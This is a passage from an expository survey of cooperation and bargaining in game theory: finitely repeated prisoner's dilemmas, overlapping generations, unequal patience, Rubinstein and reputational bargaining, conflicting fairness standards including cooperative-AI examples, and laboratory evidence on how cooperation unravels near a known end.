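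In another variant, only Ann can leave, and Ben has probably heard the rumour that she will. Cooperation can survive here too, because Ben can build a reputation for not having heard it. If he keeps cooperating, Ann will think it more likely that he hasn't.

### Seeing the end coming

One player may also notice the end sooner than the other. In Heller's model, a player who looks k steps ahead learns the length of the game when k rounds remain, counting the current one. A player gains by defecting one round before their partner does. Evolution might therefore seem to favour ever longer foresight, until nobody cooperated.

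In Heller's model, players sometimes see how far ahead their partner looks, and being short-sighted then has an advantage. Heller finds a stable population in which some players look one step ahead and the rest look three. The short-sighted players cooperate until the last round, then defect. The far-sighted players also defect in the second-to-last round, and in the round before that if they see that their partner is far-sighted too. A short-sighted player loses a point by cooperating too long, but a far-sighted partner who recognises this weakness cooperates for an extra round to exploit it later.

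The two kinds can coexist even if looking further ahead costs nothing, as long as players recognise each other's foresight neither too seldom nor too often. If they hardly ever do, short sight brings no benefit. If they nearly always do, they compete to look further ahead and defect earlier. Heller also finds many other stable populations, including some that cycle between cooperation and defection. This is the only one if players must cooperate while the end is far off and mutual cooperation is worth more than three times mutual defection. (In the running example it is worth exactly three times as much.)

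### Mistaking a lasting partner for a passing one

Sometimes an agent doesn't know whether there will be a second round at all. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) compares two mistakes such an agent can make. The agent can cooperate with someone it will never meet again, or defect against someone who would have been a partner for years.

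Suppose cooperating loses a player 1 point and gives the other player 3, as in Salmi's example, and Ann's partner uses tit-for-tat. In a single-round meeting, Ann gains 1 point by defecting. In a five-round meeting, always defecting earns her 3 points instead of 10, so she loses 7. She should cooperate if the chance that the meeting will last five rounds is above one in eight. If repeated meetings last ten rounds, any chance above one in eighteen is enough.

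Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Half the pairs played once and half played repeatedly. Each agent received an imperfect cue about which kind of game it was in and used Bayes' rule to calculate which was more likely. At first, agents nearly always defected if they concluded that the game was one-shot, but their probability of cooperating in that case could evolve.

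With these payoffs, agents who believed they were in a one-shot game were wrong 16 per cent of the time. They evolved to cooperate in 87 per cent of such games when repeated games averaged five rounds, and in 96 per cent when repeated games averaged ten. With clearer cues, agents were wrong only 7 per cent of the time but still cooperated 47 per cent of the time when repeated games averaged ten rounds.

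Those agents responded crudely, in the same way to weak and strong evidence that a game was one-shot. In a second set of simulations, the amount of evidence an agent needed could evolve instead. Agents then cooperated in about 60 per cent of games that really were one-shot, and defected in only 1 per cent of repeated ones. The main result held despite accidental defections, even when cooperators used grim. It disappeared when the benefits of cooperation were small and repeated games were short.

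This is a good explanation of why people might be generous to apparent strangers, but it gives Ann no reason to cooperate if she is certain there will be no next round. Delton and colleagues reply that nobody can be certain of this while both parties are alive. That is more convincing for people in small hunter-gatherer bands than for anonymous players in a game with a fixed end. The simulated agents also had to choose at the start whether to reciprocate or defect in every round, so none could reciprocate for a while and then defect when the end seemed near.

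### Members who leave an organisation that lasts

Public exit dates ruin Salmi's partnership because the partnership ends when the first member leaves. If a newcomer replaces each person who leaves, everyone can know everyone else's exit date and still have a reason to work. Cremer (1986) argues in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* that belonging to an organisation with no end changes the incentives of members who will leave it.

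Suppose a firm has three members. Each stays for three rounds, and after every round a new member replaces the longest-serving one. Working lowers a member's own payoff by 1 and raises the payoff of each of the other two by 1.5. The rule is that members work in their first two rounds and rest in their third. If anyone breaks it, everyone stops working permanently.

| Round of membership | Payoff from following the rule | Payoff from shirking now | Payoff from following the rule to the end |
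|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1.5, then nothing | 4 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.5, then nothing | 3.5 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The newer members work because people who will still be there next round are watching them. The member about to leave shirks, as backward induction implies, but nobody punishes this defection because it is justified under the firm's rule. If all three had joined and were leaving together, they would share a known last round and none of them would ever work.

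The example also fits another of Cremer's conclusions, that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks because they have the most to look forward to. Dickson and Shepsle, in *Working and Shirking*, study similar seniority rules for contributing to a common good. Members of different generations can prefer different rules, so the paper also models a majority vote to choose between them.

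In *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, Kandori (1992) proved a folk theorem for such organisations. If members stay and overlap for long enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that benefits them all. Unlike Benoît and Krishna's theorem for games with a known end, Kandori's does not require a second equilibrium in the stage game. But the organisation itself must have no known last round.

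People do not find these equilibria easily. Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, tested a simple version in which each person chose once and then depended on the next person's choice. A cooperator got 50 guilders if the next person cooperated and 15 if not, while a defector got 70 if the next person cooperated and 30 if not. After each choice there was a 0.9 chance that another person would follow, and everyone could see all earlier choices.

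Without a recommendation, only 5 of 31 choices were cooperative, compared with 11 of 30 when players received a recommendation to use grim. Everyone had written down a full strategy before choosing. In the group with the recommendation, many had written trigger-like strategies, most more forgiving than grim, but 42 per cent had planned to defect whatever happened before their turn. In simulations that combined this group's strategies, cooperation began at 37 per cent and soon fell to 7 per cent, below the 18 per cent in the group without a recommendation. Each unconditional defector caused the grim players who came later to defect.

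*An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared organisations that replaced one member at a time to those that replaced both members at once. Newcomers who joined an existing member responded to the organisation's history, but this raised cooperation very little.

### Unequal patience

Ann and Ben may also differ in how much they care about the future, even if neither is going to leave. The 0.5 threshold for grim applies to each player separately. If Ann's discount factor is 0.4, steady cooperation is worth 3/0.6 = 5 to her, and defecting is worth 5 + 0.4/0.6 = 5.67. She defects however patient Ben is, and since he can foresee this, he defects too. A harsher threat would not help, because she can always get at least 1 per round by defecting.

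Ben can still get some cooperation by giving Ann a larger share. Suppose they alternate between mutual cooperation and a round in which she defects while he cooperates, and any other move leads to permanent defection. In a round of mutual cooperation, keeping to the pattern is worth 5.95 to her, against 5.67 from defecting. If Ben's discount factor is 0.9, the pattern is worth 14.2 to him even at the start of a round in which she exploits him, against 10 from permanent defection. In the other rounds it is worth 15.8, against 14 from defecting. So a patient agent may have good reason to cooperate with one who exploits it half the time. Balanquit's *Equilibrium Restoration in a Class of Tolerant Strategies* likewise finds equilibria that leave both players better off even though one of them is impatient.

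Players who differ in patience can also trade payoffs across time, which creates gains that equally patient players could never have (Lehrer and Pauzner 1999, *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*). Suppose Ann, the less patient player, exploits Ben in the first two rounds and he exploits her in every round after that. When each player's payoffs are weighted by that player's own discount factor, this is as good as a steady 4.2 per round for Ann and 4.05 for Ben. Players with the same discount factor could never average more than a combined 6 per round.

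But from round 3 onwards Ann would get 0 in every round, and she could get at least 1 by defecting, so she would break the agreement as soon as her part came due. More patience wouldn't help, because her gains from the first two rounds no longer affect her choice. Lehrer and Pauzner prove that many trades fail in equilibrium however patient the players are, even though both would gain from the complete plan. Fujishige and Chen (2013) add that a longer horizon generally widens the range of possible trades.

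People readily make such trades when neither side is tempted to break them. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) paired 204 participants in a game where the two had to agree each round on who would get 6 points and who would get 1. If they failed to coordinate, both got nothing. The players could talk before the game began. In one condition, one player had a 30 per cent chance of continuing after each round and the other had 90 per cent. In nearly all these games, the player who was likely to leave got the 6 points for the first two or three rounds, and the other got them from then on. This is close to the most efficient plan, which switches after two rounds.

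Players failed to coordinate less often when their chances were 30 and 40 per cent than when both were 30 per cent, because even this small difference gave them a reason to let the less patient one go first. In this game, a player who gets only 1 point would get nothing by refusing, so the later part of the bargain needs no enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the player who has already collected can gain by defecting.

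## Bargaining when patience and ideas of fairness differ

Two agents who are both willing to cooperate still have to agree on terms. The folk theorem allows almost any division of the gains. Game theorists call this a bargaining problem because several agreements are better for both sides than none, but the two sides rank them differently.

Suppose Ann and Ben can make side payments. In the running example, mutual cooperation brings them 6 per round in total and mutual defection brings them 2, so they have a gain of 4 per round to divide. Both defect until they agree on how to divide it.

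### Taking turns to propose

Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) analyses a simple procedure. Ann proposes a division, and Ben accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, he makes a proposal in the next round, and they keep alternating until one of them accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. The only pressure to agree comes from the players' impatience.

Let d1 be Ann's discount factor and d2 Ben's. Let v1 be Ann's share of the gain when she is the one proposing, and v2 Ben's share when he is. If Ben rejects an offer, he can get v2 in the next round, which is worth d2v2 to him now. Ann therefore offers him exactly that much and keeps the rest:

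v1 = 1 − d2v2.

In the same way, v2 = 1 − d1v1. Substituting this into the first equation gives v1 = 1 − d2 + d1d2v1, and so

v1 = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1d2).

If Ann's discount factor is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.80, she gets 0.20/0.24, or about 83 per cent. Most of this comes from her patience, because she would still get 79 per cent if Ben proposed first. If both had a discount factor of 0.95, the first proposer would get only 51 per cent.

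Rubinstein proved that this is the only division possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though the game has no end. Let M be the largest share Ann could get in any such equilibrium when she proposes. Ben can count on at least 1 − d1M when his turn to propose comes, so she has to leave him at least d2(1 − d1M) now. So M can't be larger than the share the formula gives her, and the same argument shows that her smallest possible share can't be lower.

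The result depends on how delay hurts the players. If each round of delay takes a fixed amount from each player instead of a fraction, a tiny difference between those amounts can decide who gets nearly all of the gain. When Ann loses 0.01 per round and Ben loses 0.02, she gets the whole gain. If the amounts are swapped, she gets 0.01 of it, even though she proposes first.

*An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. In the model that best fitted the data, players adjusted to their last agreement and tended to refuse unequal offers.

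### A last offer

Now suppose Ann and Ben can make only a limited number of offers, and get nothing from the deal if they reject them all. Whoever makes the last offer can demand practically everything, since the other gets nothing by refusing. Working back from there with the same discount factors gives these shares:

| Offers allowed | Who makes the last offer | Ann's share if she proposes first |
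|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 100% |
| 2 | Ben | 20% |
| 3 | Ann | 96% |
| 4 | Ben | 35% |
| 10 | Ben | 62% |
| 11 | Ann | 88% |
| 20 | Ben | 78% |
| 21 | Ann | 84% |

When the deadline is close, making the last offer matters more than being patient. When it is far away, the shares approach Rubinstein's 83 per cent. In every case Ann and Ben agree on the first offer. Backward induction therefore leads to immediate agreement here, rather than to immediate defection as in the repeated dilemma, because Rubinstein's players can't break an agreement once they have made it.

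Real negotiators often settle at the last minute or not at all. In the experiment *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, tighter deadlines hardly changed people's first proposals or concessions, but pairs more often failed to agree and less often settled on an equal split. Failures increased most among pairs whose first proposals were least compatible.

### Bargainers who never give way

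Ann may also be unsure whether Ben is willing to compromise. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) add a small probability that each player is obstinate, meaning that the player makes one demand and never accepts less. This gives an ordinary player a reason to pretend to be obstinate, much as a selfish Ben had a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If the two players' demands are incompatible, they enter a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to concede.

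Suppose Ann demands 60 per cent and Ben 70 per cent, offers come quickly, and both discount the future at 5 per cent per month. If Ben concedes, he gets 40 points. Each month of waiting loses him 5 per cent of that, or 2 points, but he gains 30 points if Ann concedes first. He is willing to wait only if she concedes at a rate of at least 2/30, or 6.7 per cent, per month. Ann would get 30 points by conceding, so waiting loses her only 1.5 points per month, and she is willing to wait only if Ben concedes at a rate of at least 5 per cent per month.

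An ordinary Ann therefore has to concede faster than an ordinary Ben, so her holding out is stronger evidence of obstinacy than his. In equilibrium, both must become certain of each other's obstinacy at the same moment, since nobody would wait for a concession that can't come. Ben makes up for the weaker evidence by sometimes conceding immediately. He does so 68 per cent of the time if each player has a 1 in 100 chance of being obstinate, 90 per cent if the chance is 1 in 10,000, and 97 per cent if it is 1 in a million. So the greedier bargainer nearly always gives in at once when obstinate people are rare.

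In the limit that *Bargaining and Reputation* describes, delay disappears and each player's payoff is inversely proportional to their rate of impatience, provided that players can imitate many kinds of obstinacy. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.80, Ann gets 81 per cent, as she would in Rubinstein's model if offers came very quickly. The order of offers doesn't matter as long as both players can make them frequently. This was an advance because earlier results for bargainers with private information had depended heavily on who made the offers and the time between them, as Levin (2006) explains in lecture notes.

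Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in a laboratory by introducing obstinate types, and found that people did imitate them. Some other participants made concessions in their opening demands.

Uncertainty about a player's patience can also benefit that player. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* starts from earlier models in which the uninformed player does as badly as if she were certain to face the strongest possible opponent. In those models, Ann would get only about half if Ben's discount factor might be 0.95 instead of 0.80.

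An agent that can commit to not backing down has a reason to do so before the other does. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, compares such commitment races to two drivers heading towards each other, each wanting to be first to throw out the steering wheel. If both do it at once, they crash. Transparency could help by revealing early that an agent is preparing to commit, but it could also make the race worse, because a commitment is useful only if the other side can see it.

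### A longer future makes for harder bargaining

Rubinstein's solution gives Ann 83 per cent of the gain, but Ben would sign that agreement and then break it. In the running example, he would get 1.67 per round by keeping it, which is worth 8.3 to him at a discount factor of 0.80. If Ann plays grim, he can get 5 by defecting and 1 per round afterwards, which is worth 9. To keep him cooperating, Ann has to offer him at least 1.8 per round, which gives him 20 per cent of the gain.

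Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation in two phases. Two states first bargain over which of two agreements to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either can cheat. For the second phase, Fearon accepts the usual view among political scientists that a longer horizon helps states cooperate because it makes retaliation matter more. But a longer horizon also makes the terms of the agreement matter more, so in the first phase each state has more reason to hold out for the agreement it prefers.

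Let r be the rate at which both states discount the future, so that a low r means a long horizon. An agreement gives a state z per year, cheating gives it a per year until the other side responds after a delay of Δ years, and a breakdown then makes it lose c per year. Under grim, it keeps the agreement if

rΔ ≤ ln((a + c)/(a − z)).

A lower r makes this easier to satisfy, and so does a higher z, which is why lopsided agreements are harder to enforce.

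In the bargaining phase, state 1 gets x per year from its preferred agreement and y from the other. State 2 gets 1 − x or 1 − y. Until one concedes, they lose c1 and c2 per year. If state 2 waits, it gives up 1 − x and loses c2 as well, but it gains (x − y)/r if state 1 concedes first. It is indifferent when state 1 concedes at a yearly rate of r(1 − x + c2)/(x − y). Similarly, state 2 has to concede at a rate of r(y + c1)/(x − y). Adding the two rates and inverting the sum gives the average wait for an agreement:

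(x − y)/(r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)]).

In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, and each state loses 5 per year during the dispute. If r is 10 per cent, the average wait is one year, and the states agree within a year 63 per cent of the time. If r is 2 per cent, the average wait is five years, and they agree within a year only 18 per cent of the time. (These are the slowest equilibria. In others, one side may concede at once.)

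This refutes the claim that longer horizons always bring cooperation sooner, but it doesn't show that patient states are worse off. Because each state is indifferent between waiting and conceding, its expected payoff is the same as if it conceded immediately. In the example, delay wastes one eleventh of what the states could gain by cooperating, whether r is 10 per cent or 2 per cent. Patient states lose more years to delay, but they also value the years that follow more. States too impatient to enforce any agreement lose the entire gain. So a longer horizon helps a great deal until an agreement becomes enforceable, and after that it mostly prolongs the bargaining.

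Fearon's model also allows only two agreements. If the states could propose any compromise and knew each other's losses, they would usually agree at once, as in Rubinstein's model. If each knows only its own losses, theory allows either immediate agreement or delay, as Fearon admits. In his version with private information, each state loses between 1 and 2 per year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a state that loses 1.5 holds out for about four years and one that loses 1.1 for about seventeen. Halving the discount rate would double both times. In Busch and Wen's *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995), by contrast, players play a game between offers. Delay can occur even with full information, and its length depends on the payoffs of that game, not on the discount factor.

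In Fearon's model, if the benefits of cooperation will end on a fixed date, states agree sooner the closer that date is, because they have less to gain by holding out. Fearon recognises that a known last round could also destroy cooperation in the second phase, but he dismisses the problem on the grounds that small doubts about the players or the date remove it. He dismisses it too quickly, because only some kinds of doubt have this effect.

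Fearon cites suggestive historical evidence from studies of trade, arms control and economic policy, in which governments argued mainly about who should make concessions and worried little about cheating. He points out that selection could produce this pattern, because governments seldom negotiate seriously over agreements they don't expect to be able to enforce.

In the laboratory experiment in *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011), a higher chance of continued play led to damaging breakdowns more often, but for a different reason. Suppose that each round Ann offers Ben a share of a resource worth 1. If he rejects the offer, they fight, each loses 0.1, and the winner keeps the resource for good. Ben would win a fight with probability 0.6 now but only 0.2 from the next round on, when Ann will offer him no more than a fight would then bring. If the chance of another round is 0.8, fighting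 now is worth 2.9 to him, while accepting even the whole resource this round is worth 1.72, so he fights. If the chance is 0.5, fighting is worth 1.1 and accepting the same offer is worth 1.15, so he accepts. The result supports the general point that a long future can hurt cooperation, but the experiment doesn't test whether patient bargainers hold out longer.

### Three fair answers to one problem

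Two agents can fail to reach an agreement even when each only wants a fair one, rather than more for itself. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game that we can describe as a choice between two projects. A bridge would give Ann 4 and Ben 1, and a well would give them 2 each. If they don't choose the same project, both get 0.

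They can also let chance decide. If they build the bridge with probability p, Ann can expect 2 + 2p and Ben 2 − p. Three common standards of fairness recommend different values of p:

| Standard | What it maximises | Recommendation | Ann, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | The sum, 4 + p | Bridge | 4, 1 |
| Equal gain | The smaller of the two gains | Well | 2, 2 |
| Nash solution | The product, (2 + 2p)(2 − p) | Toss a fair coin | 3, 1.5 |

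All three standards are impartial, since they would give the same recommendation if Ann and Ben swapped places. The largest total wastes nothing, but it assumes that a point is worth as much to Ann as to Ben. The Nash solution (John Nash's answer to the bargaining problem, not his equilibrium) avoids this assumption. If we doubled all of Ben's numbers, it would still recommend the coin, while the totals for the bridge and the well would become equal. Equal gain protects Ben when Ann's opportunities improve. If the bridge were worth only 2.9 to Ann, all three standards would recommend the well. Raising its value to 4 lowers Ben's payoff under the other two standards but not under equal gain.

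Suppose Ann insists on the largest total and Ben on equal gain. She chooses the bridge, he chooses the well, and both get 0. This can happen even if neither picks the standard that favours them. If they swapped standards, each would hold out for the project that is better for the other, and both would still get 0.

### Who counts

Ann and Ben can also disagree when they share a standard but differ about whose gains it should count. Suppose Cara lives nearby and has no vote. She would get 1 from the bridge and 3 from the well. Ben counts her gains and Ann doesn't.

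| Standard | Ann, who counts two people | Ben, who counts three |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Bridge (5 against 4) | Well (7 against 6) |
| Equal gain | Well | Well |
| Nash solution | Toss a fair coin | Well |

The Nash solution picks the well, because the product of the three payoffs is 12 for the well, 9 for the coin and 4 for the bridge. Equal gain is the only rule that gives Ann and Ben the same answer, and it does so by luck. If the well were worth nothing to Cara, they would disagree under that rule too.

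Suppose Ann and Ben have $12 to divide equally. Ann thinks she should get $6. Ben thinks Cara should get an equal share too, so he asks for $8, half for himself and half for her. Their claims add up to $14. Ann can reply that if Ben cares about Cara, he should support her out of his own $6, which would leave him and Cara with $3 each. Ben can answer that this makes him pay alone for an obligation he and Ann both have. They can't settle this by appealing to equal shares, because they disagree about how many shares there are. Ann also has reason to check that Cara will receive the money, since a selfish Ben could invent dependants to justify a larger claim.

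Even a slight difference in whom agents serve can be disastrous. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower choice determines the quality of the service. Each agent's payoff equals that quality, and the agent that chose the lower number gets a bonus of 4, which they split if they tie. Each agent could be perfectly serving its own part of humanity, where the two parts have slightly different interests. If both choose 7, they get 9 each, but either could get 10 by choosing 6 instead. Each agent can likewise gain by undercutting the other at any quality above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2.

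### Learning agents with fixed ideas of fairness

In 2021 Stastny and colleagues examined whether separately trained agents could overcome such disagreements. They trained some agents with a method in which each agent took account of how its own behaviour would change what the other learned. They trained others with a version of tit-for-tat for complex games, in which an agent learned to cooperate in a way that maximised a chosen standard of fairness and to punish the other agent if it defected. They then paired separately trained agents in two games that each had one obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in two bargaining games.

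The agents generally cooperated in the first pair of games. In the bargaining games they did somewhat worse even when they shared a standard, and much worse when they didn't. One of these games used a grid with two kinds of coins. Both agents had to step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and doing so gave the largest total but favoured one of them. An agent that cared about inequality thought the less favoured player should sometimes take a coin for itself. An agent that cared only about the total treated this as defection and punished it, much as users of different assessment rules misread each other's justified defections.

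The researchers then built agents that accepted more than one standard. If the other agent's behaviour fits a different standard on its list, such an agent picks a standard again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. On a scale where 0 is a complete breakdown and 1 is the best result by one of the standards, two agents that both pursued the largest total scored 0.82 in the coin game. Two agents with conflicting fixed standards scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player held which standard. When at least one agent could switch, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.95, so flexibility helped a lot in the first arrangement and made little difference in the second.

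These were small networks that had access to each other's payoffs and chose from a list of two standards, so the scores are weak evidence of how language models bargain. The researchers also discarded some training runs in the simpler game because agents meant to seek the largest total had learned the equal outcome.

The more lasting result is that flexibility leaves an agent open to exploitation. If Ann accepts both standards and Ben accepts only equality, they will build the well, so Ben gains by being rigid. But suppose neither can be exploited, because each uses a strategy that forms an equilibrium with a partner of the same standard. Ben's strategy is part of an equilibrium in which Ann gets 2, so she can't get more than 2 against it. Ann's strategy is part of one in which Ben gets 1, so he can't get more than 1 against it. Two rigid agents can therefore get at most 3 between them, when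 the well would have given them 4 and the bridge 5.

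## What people do as a known end approaches

In laboratory experiments, people receive a payoff table, learn how many rounds there will be, and choose whether to cooperate or defect, usually without bargaining over terms. Backward induction implies that they should defect in every round, but many cooperate for a while. Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether this cooperation disappears with experience.

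Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel made a thorough attempt to settle the question in 2018. They reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants in all, which they list in their *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). They also ran a new experiment with games of four or eight rounds, in which each participant played 20 or 30 games and changed partners after each one. (A game here means the whole series of rounds with one partner.)

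### How much trust it takes to start

Backward induction gives the same advice for four rounds as for a hundred. Embrey and colleagues used a measure that does depend on length. It assumes that a partner either plays grim or always defects, and asks how likely grim has to be for cooperating to break even. Over ten rounds of the running example, Ann's totals are:

| | Ben plays grim | Ben always defects |
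|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays grim** | 30 | 9 |
| **Ann always defects** | 14 | 10 |

Playing grim gains her 16 if Ben plays grim too and loses her 1 if he always defects. It breaks even when the chance that he plays grim is 1/17, or about 0.06. The general formula is

l/((H − 1) + l − g),

where H is the number of rounds, g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both g and l are divided by the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. That difference is 2 in the running example, so g is 1 and l is 0.5. With only four rounds, the break-even chance would be 0.2.

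The measure slightly understates the selfish case for cooperating at the start, because Ann would do even better by cooperating until round 10 and then defecting. That earns 32 against grim and breaks even at 1/19.

The five earlier experiments were by Cooper and colleagues (1996), Dal Bó (2005), Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006), Friedman and Oprea (2012), and Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their payoffs and lengths imply very different break-even chances:

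| Experiment | Rounds | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 10 | 0.08 |
| Friedman and Oprea, two milder payoff tables | 8 | 0.10 and 0.11 |
| Andreoni and Miller | 10 | 0.15 |
| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 10 | 0.26 |
| Dal Bó | 4 | 0.31 and 0.35 |
| Friedman and Oprea, two harsher payoff tables | 8 | 0.44 and 0.57 |
| Dal Bó | 2 | 0.87, and above 1 |

(A value above 1 means that always defecting does better even against a partner who is certain to play grim.)

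Embrey and colleagues found that the measure accounts for an important part of the variation in first-round cooperation. By the end of Andreoni and Miller's sessions, more than 60 per cent of players in ten-round games cooperated in round 1, but fewer than 10 per cent did in round 10. In Dal Bó's four-round games, cooperation had fallen to about 20 per cent after ten games. Friedman and Oprea found that cooperation grew with experience when the payoffs favoured it and shrank when they didn't. Length also matters in the centipede game. After ten games, fewer than 10 per cent of McKelvey and Palfrey's players stopped at the first move, and fewer than 2 per cent did so in the longer version.

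### Why the evidence on unravelling seemed to conflict

In 1986 Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported on people who had played 25 ten-round games. By the last five games, nearly all pairs cooperated for a while and then both defected until the end. The round in which players intended to defect first fell from an average of 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25, which looks like backward induction happening slowly. These averages are unreliable because the researchers inferred some intentions from players' written comments, and could do so for a different subset of players in each game. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the average round of first defection instead rose over 20 games, from below 2 to above 5.

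Both results can be right, because the average round of first defection depends on how many pairs establish cooperation and how long it lasts. Suppose that in the first game, one pair in ten cooperates until someone defects in round 9, and in the other nine pairs someone defects in round 1. The average first defection is in round 1.8. Twenty games later, seven pairs in ten establish cooperation, but someone defects in round 7. The average has risen to 5.2, even though cooperation ends two rounds earlier in the pairs that establish it.

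Embrey and colleagues found that people learn to cooperate at the start and settle on threshold strategies, cooperating conditionally up to a chosen round and defecting from then on. Among pairs that get cooperation going, the first defection comes earlier as players gain experience, whatever the payoffs and number of rounds.

Players don't seem to decide when to defect by working through the backward induction. Kagel and McGee had pairs of people play as teams and recorded their discussions. Teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and to defect one round before that, but they didn't consider that their opponents might be reasoning in the same way. A player who thinks like this moves to an earlier round only after an opponent has defected first, so cooperation takes many games to unravel. Friedman and Oprea also tried a version in continuous time, where players could respond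 almost at once, and cooperation rose dramatically. A player gains very little by defecting first if the other can retaliate immediately.

### Changing what players believe about their partners

Kreps and colleagues had argued that selfish players cooperate because their partner might be a reciprocator. Andreoni and Miller tested this by changing how likely that was. One group played 20 ten-round games with other people. A second group did the same but knew they had a 50 per cent chance of playing a computer programmed with tit-for-tat. In a third group, that chance was one in a thousand. A fourth group played 200 single rounds with changing partners, so nobody could build a reputation.

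Cooperation was highest in the group with a 50 per cent chance of meeting the computer and lowest in the single rounds, as the theory implies. The group with a one-in-a-thousand chance cooperated about as much as the group that had no computer at all. Both groups cooperated far more than backward induction predicts, so the participants must have had their own doubts about each other or their own reasons to cooperate.

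Those doubts were justified. Some players kept cooperating through all 200 single rounds, where it couldn't benefit them, though Embrey and colleagues report that the rate of cooperation was below 30 per cent in the last ten. Andreoni and Miller call this "homemade altruism", because people bring it with them to the laboratory. In other experiments with single dilemmas, 40 to 60 per cent of people typically cooperate. Not all of them would reciprocate in a longer game, but if only a quarter did, their share of all players would still exceed the 0.06 that Ann needs over ten rounds.

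A later experiment counts against the reputation theory. In 2015 Cox and colleagues ran a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first in each round, and they showed some first movers how their partner had played in an earlier experiment. If cooperation depended on uncertainty about the partner, seeing this record should have reduced cooperation, but cooperation increased. Cox and colleagues explain this by assuming that players guess when their partner will stop cooperating and use that guess to decide when to stop themselves, without considering what the partner expects of them.

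Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, tested a prediction about people who cooperate if they think their partner is likely enough to do so. They used the same kind of two-round game as in their later experiment with Kuhn, with a fixed total of stakes divided between the rounds. In their model, each person has a threshold for how likely their partner must be to cooperate. Suppose a quarter of people always prefer to cooperate, a quarter never do, and the thresholds of the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a single round, those who always prefer to cooperate and those with thresholds below one half then cooperate, which together is half the population.

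With two rounds, moving more of the stakes to the second round should increase cooperation in the first. Past a certain point, though, it should also make cooperation break down more often in the second round between players who both cooperated in the first. In the model, players earn most when the second round is worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. The experiment confirmed that leaving most of the stakes for the second round was best, which fits a population with many conditional cooperators.

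### Four hundred games

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, which is too short to show where unravelling ends. Embrey and colleagues extrapolated from their data that cooperation would eventually disappear, but thought this would happen too slowly to observe in a laboratory. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoided this time limit by having people play online, 20 ten-round games a day on 20 consecutive weekdays. Of the 113 people who started, 94 stayed to the end. Each player got 5 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 1. Over ten rounds, these payoffs give a break-even chance of 0.11.

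More than 80 per cent of players cooperated in round 1 on the first day. In the first week, players defected earlier and earlier, much as in the shorter experiments. After day 7, by which time people had played about 140 games, the timing of the first defection did not change significantly from one day to the next. Overnight breaks also partly restored cooperation. Cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 was about 17 and 14 percentage points higher, respectively, in the first game of a day than in the last game of the day before.

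The averages combine two kinds of player. Mao and colleagues identified a strategy for each person in each game and found that 58 of the 94 gradually moved from full conditional cooperation (cooperating to the end unless their partner defected) to defecting in round 10, then round 9, and in some cases round 8 or 7. The other 36 hardly ever defected first, and they used full conditional cooperation in at least 80 per cent of their games after the first week. They earned significantly less than the others on every day but the first.

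About 16 per cent of games had no defection, as expected if 40 per cent of players were like this and were paired at random (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). In a survey at the end, 38 people said they had deliberately cooperated for as long as their partner did, and 33 of them were among the 36. A single session would have given too high a count, because many others started out the same way. One of these others reported starting to defect too after "being cheated over and over again in the final rounds".

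The minority of resilient cooperators can explain why the majority stopped defecting earlier and earlier. Suppose 40 per cent of players are resilient and all the others start to defect in the same round. With Mao's payoffs, a player who starts one round sooner gains 2 against each of the others and loses 2 against each resilient cooperator, an average gain of 0.4, so defection moves earlier. But if it reaches round 7, a player who waits until round 10 gains 6 against each resilient cooperator and loses only 2 against each of the others, an average gain of 1.2. The players then have no reason to keep moving earlier together. In the experiment, the round in which the majority started to defect settled at about 8.2 on average.

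Mao and colleagues simulated players who learn from their past opponents and got a similar pattern, which lasted for at least 4,000 games. With no resilient cooperators, the simulated players eventually defected from round 1. The critical share of resilient cooperators was about 10 per cent, and a short calculation gives the same figure. If everyone except the resilient cooperators defects from round 1, a player who waits until round 10 to defect gains 18 against a resilient cooperator and loses 2 against anyone else, so waiting is better on average if more than a tenth of players are resilient.

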